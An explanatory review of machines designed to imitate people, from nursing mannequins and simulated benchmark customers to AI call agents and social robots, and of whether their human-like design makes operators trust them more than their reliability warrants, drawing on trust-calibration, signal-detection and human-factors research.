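# Machines built to imitate people, and when they weaken an operator's calibrated trust

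## Machines built to imitate people, and what calibrated trust in them means

Purpose-built human imitation is the practice of designing a machine to look, speak or behave like a person for a specific task, such as training, testing or customer service. Student nurses practise on mannequins that breathe. Software companies test their customer-service programs on artificial customers, and someone who phones a bank may hear a cloned human voice. The practice is older than today's language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent text. But language models have made it much easier, because a paragraph of instructions is now enough to produce a passable customer or patient.

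The operator of a machine built to imitate people is whoever runs it, supervises it or works alongside it, and so must decide how far to rely on it. A trainee or customer who only talks to it is not an operator. The operator needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can actually do in the situation at hand. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. A good imitation may weaken calibration, because a machine that talks like a competent person may invite the confidence people give to competent people. Whether it does depends a good deal on how one defines trust and what one counts as a mistake.

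### Four uses and their operators

Medical schools have long used simulated patients, actors or machines that play a patient so that a trainee can practise. SimMan, from the Norwegian company Laerdal, is a full-body mannequin with a pulse, a chest that rises and falls, and a voice that an instructor can supply from out of sight. The instructor is the operator, who sets the mannequin's condition, watches the trainee treat it, and then has to decide whether a good session means the trainee is ready for the ward. The mannequin can be realistic in two ways. Surface realism is how closely it looks and sounds like a patient. Functional fidelity is how closely it responds as a patient would in the respects that matter for the task, such as whether its blood pressure drops when the trainee misses a bleed. The same distinction applies to language-model patients, which simulate only the conversation.

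In software testing, the machine that imitates a person is a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer so that developers can test another AI system. The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, describes a simulated user that receives a goal, such as booking a flight, and an AI agent that must meet that goal through conversation while using software tools and following company policy. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that, to pass any of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the agent must leave the database in exactly the specified state and include the required information in its replies. Simulated users can now also speak. In Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, which covers 278 tasks, the simulated caller and the agent can interrupt and talk over each other. The operator is the developer who uses the score to decide whether the agent is ready to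 serve the public.

Customer service usually leaves the operator in the background, but *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a product that lets one operator supervise up to four AI-led calls at once. Alerts show when a call needs attention. The operator can then guide the AI privately, or take over the conversation and later hand it back, without the caller having to repeat anything.

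Social robots are the most visible example of machines built to imitate people. SoftBank's Pepper is a wheeled humanoid about the height of a seven-year-old, with large eyes and a tablet on its chest. Shops and care homes have used it to greet and direct visitors. Its operator is the staff member who decides which questions to leave to it and when to step in.

### What the operator can get wrong

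Trust in these settings can mean a belief about what the imitating machine itself can do (trust in ability) or a belief about how well the imitation predicts the behaviour of real people (trust as a stand-in).

The call-centre supervisor mostly needs to know whether the AI can handle this caller's problem. It makes no difference to her whether a human agent would have phrased things the same way. The tau-bench developer only needs to know whether an agent that satisfies the simulated customer would also satisfy real customers. An instructor using a mannequin needs both beliefs to be right, because the machine has to work and the trainee's success on it has to carry over to patients.

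Evidence that a simulated person converses well is poor evidence that it behaves like real people, and can even be evidence against that. A simulated customer that never loses patience and always has the booking number ready would be a very able conversationalist but a poor guide to how people who phone airlines behave. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two directly by running tau-bench with human users.

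However, misplaced trust in a simulation does not always come from its realism. *J-tau* reports that some tau-bench tasks have no solution or no single right answer, and that the way the benchmark combines its scores overestimates some models. A developer who overtrusts a score for those reasons would have done so even if the simulated customer had sounded nothing like a person.

### Design and attribution

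Human-like design is the set of human features a maker gives a machine, such as a name, a face, a voice, warmth or human timing. Anthropomorphism occurs when the person facing the machine attributes human traits to it. *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a pure example of human-like design. The company Voices records professional voice talent for AI platforms to clone, matches speakers to platforms on 20 variables, and uses custom scripts so that the clone pronounces brand names correctly. A caller who comes away feeling that someone sympathetic was listening has anthropomorphized the machine.

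People can anthropomorphize a machine heavily even when its design does little to encourage it. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, had no face or voice and worked by simple manipulation of the user's own text, yet users who knew its limits still credited it with understanding and motives. A robot with a human appearance and a synthetic voice, on the other hand, can strike people as uncanny. Individuals also differ in their tendency to anthropomorphize, which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues trace to how readily a person reasons from human experience, how much they need to make an unpredictable thing predictable, and how much they want company.

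If researchers find that people who hear a machine speak in a warm voice trust it more than a group who hear a flat one, they have shown that the design affects trust. To conclude that anthropomorphism caused the effect, they would also have to measure what human qualities people attributed to the machine.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines, drawing on research into trust between people and on studies of pilots and plant operators. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is a behaviour, using the system's output or actions. They link the two with a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes,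 attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action when circumstances permit.

Circumstances often prevent an operator's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to engage it. At a given level of trust, people rely on the machine more when they doubt their own skill and take manual control when they are sure of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone who distrusts a system may also have no choice but to use it.

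A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what an operator will do. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice by behaviour, and they conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice when they should. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, rating their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The participants barely distinguished between the three, which is another weakness of such ratings, and their judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Both sources mostly concern laypeople (20 of the 22 experiments in the review used novices), so their findings may not apply to a call-centre supervisor or a clinical instructor, who is neither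 a novice nor new to the machine.

Lee and See use "calibration" narrowly, for the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. They add two further properties of good trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if she trusts an agent that succeeds half the time almost as much as one that nearly always succeeds. Specificity is whether she trusts the right part of the system at the right moment. A supervisor with high functional specificity might let the AI read out an account balance unchecked but check it whenever it offers to waive a fee. With high temporal specificity, she would also become warier when the line is bad or after a software update. This report uses "calibrated trust" in a wider sense that includes all three properties.

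There is some evidence that operators can judge how far to trust each machine separately. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in a similar, independent one.

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual terms for what happens when operators' trust is poorly calibrated. In 1997 they distinguished several ways of using automation badly, including misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. According to Lee and See, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. Their example of misuse at sea is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed. For disuse, they cite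 paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people left to run it. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. This is relevant to supervisors with four calls each, because in experiments that Lee and See recount, people who only had to watch an automatic system caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other work, including experienced pilots, missed many when the system was usually reliable. The automation did not have to seem human for this to happen. If a contact centre gives its AI a warmer voice and its supervisors more calls, the supervisors may miss errors because of the extra calls rather than the voice.

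Lee and See are wary of imitation but don't reject it. Their first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They warn that a talking conversational partner may lead people to attribute human characteristics to the automation and to expect things it cannot deliver. But they also suggest that designers might vary how synthetic a voice sounds to signal how much trust it deserves, much as a degraded image makes people trust a display less. On that suggestion, designers can adjust human-likeness, and the mistake would be to keep it high when the machine's output is uncertain.

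### Four outcomes of advice

Judging whether reliance is appropriate requires looking at individual pieces of advice. "Advice" here means any output the operator can accept or reject, such as a proposed answer to a caller or a test result that ranks one agent above another. Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it.

| | Operator follows it | Operator overrides it |
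|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate override |

An experiment that counts only the errors people accept can mislead badly, because a supervisor who overrides everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well employees work with AI, therefore requires measuring both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

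The table doesn't account for what the supervisor thought before she saw the AI's proposal, a problem Raees and Papangelis discuss. If she already thought a refund was due and the AI proposes one, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on it. Some experiments therefore record the person's own judgement before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use this stricter approach and ten use the simpler one in the table.

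*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that calibration presupposes somebody can establish which advice was correct and that the standard of correctness stays the same while the person uses the system. The paper accepts this for well-defined problems but argues that researchers have applied the idea far beyond them. The objection is stronger for some of the four uses than for others. An auditor can check whether an AI agent applied a refund policy correctly. It is much harder to establish whether a trainee who did well on a mannequin is ready for patients, and the answer may come months later or never. Of the two beliefs, trust as a stand-in is more vulnerable to the objection, because the only direct way to check it is to observe the real people whom the simulation was meant to replace.

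### Discrimination and readiness to follow

An operator may follow more wrong advice because she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong, or because she has become more willing to follow any advice. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking out faint signals from noise, distinguishes between these causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight of AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to model advice-taking.

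Suppose that every piece of advice leaves the operator with some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so that some wrong advice looks better than some right advice. The operator follows whatever passes a certain threshold. Call the share of right advice that she follows *H*, the hit rate, and the share of wrong advice that she follows *F*, the false-alarm rate. Then, if the impressions have bell-shaped distributions of equal spread,

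$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (a half becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The quantity *d′* is discrimination: the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes. At zero the operator follows both equally often. The quantity *c* is the position of the threshold. A negative *c* means a general readiness to follow, and a positive *c* means a general reluctance.

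Estimates of *d′* require a fair number of errors. An operator who has seen three mistakes and caught them all has a false-alarm rate of zero, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual fix, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains, is to add one half to each count.

Berger and colleagues studied how people use AI advice, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a *d′* of roughly 0.4, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a *c* of about +0.6, meaning that they were reluctant to take either. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, which is close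 to chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the advice there would have raised accuracy considerably. None of the ten datasets involved a machine that imitated a person, but they do suggest that many users start out relying on AI too little, in which case a feature that makes people more trusting could well improve their decisions.

### A worked example

Take an operator who receives 400 pieces of advice, of which 300 are right. With a plain system she follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong. The maker then adds a name, a voice and a pleasant manner, and changes nothing else. Now she follows 92% of the right advice and 62% of the wrong. (The figures are invented for the purpose.)

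| | Plain system | Human-like system |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80% | 92% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 62% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Threshold, *c* | −0.29 | −0.86 |
| Appropriate decisions if 300 of 400 are right | 300 | 314 |
| Appropriate decisions if 160 of 400 are right | 272 | 238 |

With the plain system she makes 300 appropriate decisions, 240 by following right advice and 60 by overriding wrong advice. With the human-like system she makes 314, 276 by following right advice and 38 by overriding wrong advice. Her decisions have improved overall, even though over-reliance has risen by more than half, from 40 cases to 62, which would sound alarming if reported alone. She distinguishes right advice from wrong exactly as well as before, and only her threshold for following advice has changed.

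If only 160 of the 400 pieces of advice are right and she follows the same percentages, she makes 272 appropriate decisions with the plain system (128 plus 144) and about 238 with the human-like one (147 plus 91). The shift in trust that gained 14 appropriate decisions before now loses about 34. At these percentages, the two systems break even when about 65% of the advice is right.

Whether more trust worsens calibration therefore depends on how reliable the system is. At a discrimination of 1.1, the best threshold for the 75% reliable system is about −1.0, and the human-like design happens to move the operator almost exactly there. For the 40% reliable system, the best threshold is about +0.4, which would give her about 288 appropriate decisions, and the human-like design moves her further from it. A well-calibrated operator would have moved her threshold when the system got worse. The percentages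 stay fixed because the operator in the example did not notice the change. A human-like design that kept her from noticing would do harm even if it did not affect her discrimination.

Counting appropriate decisions also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, though they are seldom equally bad. In the 75% case, the human-like design leads people to follow 36 more pieces of right advice but also 22 more pieces of wrong advice. If following a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as overriding a right one, the operator is better off with the plain system. The ratio is probably lower than that for a contact centre that gives out store opening hours, and surely higher for one that handles medication queries.

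Good results can even hide a loss of discrimination. Suppose the human-like system had led her to follow 72% of the wrong advice instead of 62%, while she still followed 92% of the right advice. Her *d′* would have dropped from 1.1 to about 0.8, meaning she had become worse at spotting errors. If 300 of the 400 pieces of advice were right, she would still make 304 appropriate decisions, four more than with the plain system, and an employer who looked only at that total would see an improvement. If only 160 were right, she would make 214 appropriate decisions, compared with 272 with the plain system.

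## The view that realism itself misleads

Some researchers think that human-like designs lead people to follow more wrong advice, as in the worked example, and that the realism itself is the cause. They think a lifelike display or a human voice is enough to make people expect more than they will get, even when nobody has lied about the machine and people know what they are dealing with. The evidence comes from research on visual displays and on how people treat computers and robots.

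### Naive realism

The clearest statement of this view, *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005), reviews a series of studies for the US Navy of displays that show where ships and aircraft are. Users strongly preferred lifelike three-dimensional scenes and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John blame "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays", which they call naive realism.

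They trace this faith to misconceptions about eyesight. People think seeing is easy because it feels effortless, and they picture the eye as projecting the scene onto a screen inside the head. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, also underestimated the problem. In the 1960s he gave an undergraduate a summer to program a computer to see, and the student failed.

People also overestimate how accurately they see. Any flat image fits countless different scenes, and the brain settles on one by making assumptions, for example that light comes from above. In a perspective view, depth shrinks faster with distance than width does, but the brain assumes that both shrink at the same rate, so people underestimate distances towards the back of the scene. They seldom discover the error, because it is negligible within arm's reach, where they could check.

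Lastly, people think they take in everything in view. The psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had an experimenter ask pedestrians for directions. Two men then carried a door between the speakers, and a different experimenter swapped places with the first while the door hid them. Most pedestrians kept talking without noticing the change.

People who hold these beliefs will naturally want a display that looks like the world, because they expect their eyes to pick out what they need from it. But such a display can at best reproduce ordinary vision, including its faults. Smallman and St. John argue that designers share users' beliefs and that better graphics keep making realism easier to achieve, so displays become more lifelike whether or not they work better.

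### Lifelike icons and plain symbols

In *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001) had 32 students search a map of a coastal battle area. Each scene contained 48 ships and aircraft, and the students had to click on six of a kind, such as six fighters. Half the students saw miniature models of the craft, and the other half saw standard military symbols, such as a B inside a frame for a bomber. In each group, some had a flat map and some had a 3-D view.

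The students with lifelike icons in a 3-D view picked the wrong type of craft more than 20% of the time and were slower than everyone else. When they had to find craft heading in a particular direction, their error rate was over 36%, compared with about 2% for the other groups. One reason is that a plane flying level to the north-east looks, in perspective, much like one climbing to the east. Another is that real aircraft look alike and lifelike icons preserve the resemblance, whereas a designer can make two symbols as different as she likes. Yet users in this line of research preferred the 3-D icons and thought they would help.

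Realistic displays do not perform worse in general. The same students took about five seconds less to find craft of a given speed with icons than with symbols, and on the flat map icons were also quicker for finding a heading. Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, report that 3-D views work better than flat ones for grasping the shape of an object or a stretch of terrain, but worse for judging exactly where things are relative to each other. They suggest that users get their bearings in 3-D and then switch to a flat map to work. Skulmowski, Nebel and colleagues (2021), in *Is a Preference for Realism Really Naive After All?*, add that realism can help learners.

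The better-supported claim is that people overestimate how much realism they need. *Naïve Realism*, a 2011 article by Smallman and Maia Cook, describes two experiments on planning a concealed route across terrain, in which participants generally made this mistake. A less detailed display made it easier to see the overall shape of the terrain, which is what people need to see to hide a route. Participants with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, while those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback on their performance. This is the kind of miscalibration that matters to an operator, and the results suggest that the people worst at the task may also be the slowest to notice it.

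### A replay tool that people kept using

The Navy research also produced a tool that felt natural but did not work. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes asked 35 members of the public to watch a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an aircraft coming within 50 miles of their ship or suddenly losing height. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

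Some participants had no help. Others could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed. Another group had a table beside the map, and software added a line of text to it for each change it detected. Clicking on a line highlighted the aircraft.

| | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time to report a change from a blank period |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
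| Replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Change table | 1 second | 10 seconds |

People with the change table missed no changes. People with replay were slower than people with no tool, because watching it took time and they often failed to spot the change anyway. They still kept using it, about 31 times in the first session, 34 in the second and 31 in the third. St. John and colleagues take this as a sign of naive faith in the tool.

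The result is a little weaker than it sounds. Smallman and St. John write that replay made users miss new changes, but in the experiment replay users were slower than people with no tool and did not miss more changes. Each participant also had only one tool, so nobody using replay could learn that the table was better. The table also detected changes automatically, which replay did not, so much of its advantage may come from that and have little to do with realism.

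Two other groups allow a fairer comparison, since both had automatic detection. One group saw red markers on the changed aircraft only during a replay. The other had no replay, and the markers stayed on the map until the participant had dealt with them. The replay group missed more changes, though it also had to ask for information that the other group could see the whole time. The experiment shows convincingly that people can go on relying on a natural-seeming tool that slows them down, but it is less convincing on whether the naturalness caused the delay.

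### ELIZA and social responses to computers

The social version of the view is about machines that seem like people. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects a patient's statements back. The program looked for keywords, swapped the pronouns and fitted the rest into a stock sentence. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". When no keyword matched, it vaguely invited the user to continue.

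Weizenbaum chose a therapist for his program to imitate because a therapist can talk as if he knew almost nothing about the world. In his 1966 example, a patient tells her psychiatrist that she went for a long boat ride, and he asks her to tell him about boats. She assumes that he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. A user who reads the same question on a screen may likewise credit the program with a purpose it doesn't have.

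Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her wish for privacy doesn't show that she believed the program was competent. He also reported that some practising psychiatrists thought the program could develop into an almost fully automatic form of therapy. Their view is much closer to overtrust, because they were judging what the program might be fit to do.

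Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford turned such anecdotes into experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". Their method, set out in 1994, was to take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and see whether the finding still held. In one experiment, participants rated a computer that had tutored them. They rated it higher when they answered on that computer than on another computer or on paper, as if to spare its feelings. In another, people did more work for a computer that had helped them. Participants also rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as better on technical subjects.

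Participants didn't believe that computers had feelings or a sex, and agreed it would be inappropriate to treat them as if they did. Nass and Youngme Moon explained the behaviour in 2000 as mindlessness, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A familiar cue, such as on-screen words that respond to what someone types, triggers a habit from dealing with people, and the person stops paying attention to the signs that the habit doesn't fit. If that is right, telling an operator that her system is only a program won't help much, because she already knows it.

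But these experiments used ordinary desktop computers of the 1990s, some of which showed only text. If such simple machines can trigger the habit, a cloned voice or a realistic face may not add much to it, and the experiments are then better evidence for a claim about computers in general than for one about realism. The habit may also be temporary. When researchers repeated early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer treated desktop computers this way. One explanation is that people have become used to the machines and developed separate habits for dealing with them.

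### What people think a robot can see

A staff member working with the robot Pepper has to judge what it has detected. If she points at a shelf and says "over there", whether Pepper saw the gesture depends on its cameras and software, which she can't inspect by looking at its face. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people need to know what a robot knows about its surroundings to talk to it or work around it, and that most people don't understand its sensors well enough to tell.

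In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested this with films of the robot Pepper. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, and the robot pointed to the correct one when asked. Then a curtain came between the robot and the baskets, and the experimenter moved the ball. An eye tracker recorded which arm the viewer glanced at before the robot moved, to show where the viewer expected it to point.

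With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 viewers looked towards the arm on the side of the ball's old location. They assumed that the robot, like a person, could not see through the cloth. With a transparent curtain, which a person could see through, four of ten looked towards the old location and six towards the new one, about what guessing would produce. That result doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply assume a humanoid has human senses, though the numbers are tiny because most of the 30 people in each group gave no usable glance.

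Another experiment used the blackout curtain, but with baskets that made distinctive sounds, so that a person behind the curtain could have told by ear where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that viewers expected the robot to work it out too. But according to the paper's results section, all eight usable glances went to the arm for the old location, which would mean the opposite under the paper's own scoring. "Left" is probably a slip for "right", but until someone clears that up, this experiment is weak evidence.

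The films also show that judging a robot by human abilities can make people expect too little of it. Some robots can sense through materials that block human sight, and a viewer who assumes they see as people do will underestimate them. A staff member who makes that mistake might needlessly carry things into the robot's view, or assume it can't record her from behind a screen.

Viewers' predictions about robots whose abilities differed from a person's improved with experience, from 26% correct on the first trial to 64% on the second and around 70% after that. The benefit of advance warning was less clear. Viewers who were told what the robot could and couldn't sense were right in 24 of 38 predictions, compared with 16 of 36 for viewers who weren't. With so few predictions, that difference could be chance, but the warning did make a reliable difference in the blackout-curtain trial.

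### From a human cue to an unobserved ability

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanoid Factors* that a humanoid's looks and movements lead people to attribute intent, understanding and social competence to it, and so to expect human-like responses that its abilities may not support. The paper is a framework for designers and takes this claim from earlier work.

1. The machine displays something that people normally meet only in other people, such as a fluent apology.
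2. In people, that feature comes with a bundle of abilities. Almost anyone who can apologise fluently for a delayed suitcase can also understand that the suitcase is delayed, and remember it a minute later.
3. The feature therefore calls up a model of a person, and the operator uses the model to predict what the machine will do.
4. The model supplies abilities that she has never seen the machine exercise.
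5. Where the machine lacks one of them, she relies on it wrongly until a failure corrects her, if she notices the failure.

The second step is reasonable among people, which is why the mistake is hard to avoid. But a designer can separate the traits in the bundle. For example, a company can add a sympathetic voice to a customer-service agent in an afternoon without changing whether it checks the baggage records.

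The argument also predicts that the operator will hand over the wrong tasks. If the agent sounds equally warm when it is right and when it is wrong, the warmth doesn't help her tell the two apart, and on its own it should only make her readier to follow. But she also uses the human model to decide which tasks to hand over, choosing those that a person who talked like that could manage. Her trust would then lack functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense. For example, she might let the agent waive a fee unsupervised because it had explained the fee so clearly.

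### Where the evidence falls short

Most of the steps have some support, but no single study here follows an operator from the human cue to the wrong decision.

The display studies have the best measurements of performance, but they concern a different mistake from overtrusting an AI agent. The Navy users overrated their own ability to get information from a picture, whereas a call-centre supervisor who overtrusts an AI agent overrates the agent. Someone could easily make one mistake without the other, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the other.

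Medical simulation may be closer to the Navy case. An instructor watching a trainee treat a breathing mannequin sees a rich and familiar scene, and may overestimate how much it tells her about how the trainee would do on a ward. None of the display experiments tested that, however, and Smallman and St. John themselves treat training simulators as a separate matter. Firefighters, they point out, have to learn to cope with smoke, heat and noise, so realism can be part of the task. (Simulators can still teach the wrong thing, as investigators found after the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001.)

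The icon result is a better analogy. Lifelike aircraft icons were hard to tell apart because real aircraft are. A person who knows the answer and a person who is confidently guessing often sound alike, so a faithful imitation of human speech would have the same problem. A plain system that printed doubtful answers in red would be less like a person and easier to supervise. However, the Navy studies did not test speech, so designers would still need to test this argument.

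The social experiments are about people, but most of them don't measure how competent people think a computer is. Someone can be polite to a computer, or return it a favour, without thinking that it will get the next question right. The experiment with male and female voices is an exception, because social habits did change how informative people thought the machine was. But whether a voice raised or lowered those ratings depended on the topic, so the experiment can't show that a human voice makes people trust a machine more in general.

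In an experiment that Eun-Ju Lee published in 2010, participants felt more drawn to a computer that flattered them than to one that made generic comments, but they were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to reject its answers. A designer who measured only how much people liked the machine would have wrongly concluded that flattery increased reliance. The suspicion disappeared when participants had a second task to do at the same time. That should worry anyone who gives supervisors four calls at once, because the people with the least attention to spare may be the ones who lose that suspicion.

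It is also unclear how much the human appearance contributes. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. The robots were a one-armed Toyota machine, which scores about 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of human likeness; Nao, a small humanoid that scores 46; and Nadine, which looks very much like a woman and scores 97. Participants then wrote the explanations they would expect the robot to give for various chores.

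The share of explanations implying that the robot perceived, thought or wanted something was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Appearance therefore made a modest difference. The scoring was generous, since an explanation such as "To keep the plant healthy" counted as crediting the robot with a desire. Participants had read that all three robots worked autonomously around the house, and Kopecka and Such think this may explain why the figure was high even for the least human-looking one.

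Participants also chose three words to describe their robot. They called Nadine human-like and eerie more often than the other robots, but they didn't call it intelligent or useful more often. "Useful" or "helpful" came up most often for the Toyota machine, 29 times compared with 20 for Nadine, though that difference was not statistically reliable. Participants attributed slightly more of a mind to Nadine, but they showed no sign of thinking it would be better at the housework.

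## The view that realism is useful and trust follows results

The opposite view is that human-like design mostly helps. On this view, people use a machine better when they can interact with it as they would with a person, and their trust soon depends on how well it works, whatever they expected at first. Medical training is a good place to test this view because a practice patient has to resemble a real one to be useful, and medical schools examine their students anyway.

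### Why a human-like partner might help

A machine that holds a conversation takes less learning than most new software, because anyone who can question a patient already knows roughly how to question an imitation of one. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, describe social cues as something designers can manipulate to give a robot an apparent gender, personality or emotion. Such cues could help people recognise which of their existing habits to apply. The mindless social behaviour that Nass and Moon described would then be convenient, at least where the habit fits the machine.

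A dentistry study gives this view some support. In *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients to Support Clinical Decision-Making*, BaHammam (2026) had 41 second-year dental students in Riyadh interview two simulated patients by text, in eight groups. Without guidance on how to phrase their questions, every group managed to take a history and draw up a treatment plan. But the students didn't treat the machine quite as they would a person. They typed things like "Ur birthday" and "Impact on daily life?", as people do with a search engine, though English was not their first language and typing discourages long questions. If people drop their habits of talking to humans this easily, those habits save them some instruction, but they get less practice at talking to patients.

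A stronger argument is that some skills need a partner who responds. A student can learn from a list which questions belong in a medical history, but to learn how to choose the next question based on the last answer, or how to get a reticent person to say what is wrong, she needs something that answers, and not too helpfully. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) describes SimPatient, a chatbot whose developers instruct it to be "medically naïve and reluctant to volunteer information". This reluctance is part of the simulator's functional fidelity, because without it students couldn't practise drawing information out of a patient.

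Actors can do all this, but they cost money, need training and scheduling, and get tired of playing distressing scenes. A language-model patient is available at any hour, as often as the student likes. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a review, reports that more than half of the studies it covers concern AI patients or generated clinical simulations. Schools use them mainly for low-stakes practice, often outside timetabled hours.

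Lastly, distrust can keep a good tool from being used. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions military robots that nobody ever took out of the box, often because they had a bad reputation or looked complicated to operate. A more familiar way of giving orders might have led people to use some of them. The paper's best-known example, a robot called SWORD, supports the argument less well. Soldiers in Iraq never used it in the field, although it was operational, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. They had reason to distrust it, and a friendlier design would not have helped them.

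Hancock and colleagues also describe a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts for its excellent work. The soldiers themselves attributed human qualities to the robot because it was good at its job.

### What predicts trust in robots

The claim that trust follows performance rests largely on the same meta-analysis, in which Hancock and colleagues pooled results from earlier studies. They found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten reported usable correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 reported usable experiments.

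| Factor | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Effect on trust in experiments (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Task and surroundings | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

Performance includes reliability and false alarms. Attributes include human likeness, personality and how close the robot is to the person. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in trust associated with the factor, about 12% for performance and 0.1% for attributes. The other measure, *d*, is the difference in average trust between two groups, expressed in standard deviations.

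The correlations fit this view well, but the experiments, which are better evidence of cause, fit it less well. A *d* of 0.47 for attributes means that the average participant who met the robot with the attribute reported more trust than about 68% of those who met it without. The corresponding figure for performance is about 76%, but it comes from only two studies. Performance therefore affects trust, but attributes do too, and a robot's personality can raise trust without any improvement in its work. We cannot tell from the pooled figure how much of the 0.47 comes from human likeness in particular.

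The correlations for performance also varied widely between studies. Sampling error accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so the average of 0.34 probably combines quite different situations.

A more basic problem is that these correlations can't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose operators expect a robot that succeeds 60% of the time to succeed 80% of the time, and one that succeeds 75% of the time to succeed 95% of the time. Their trust would follow performance perfectly but be 20 points too high in both cases. Almost all the studies also measured trust with a single questionnaire after one interaction, so they provide little evidence about reliance.

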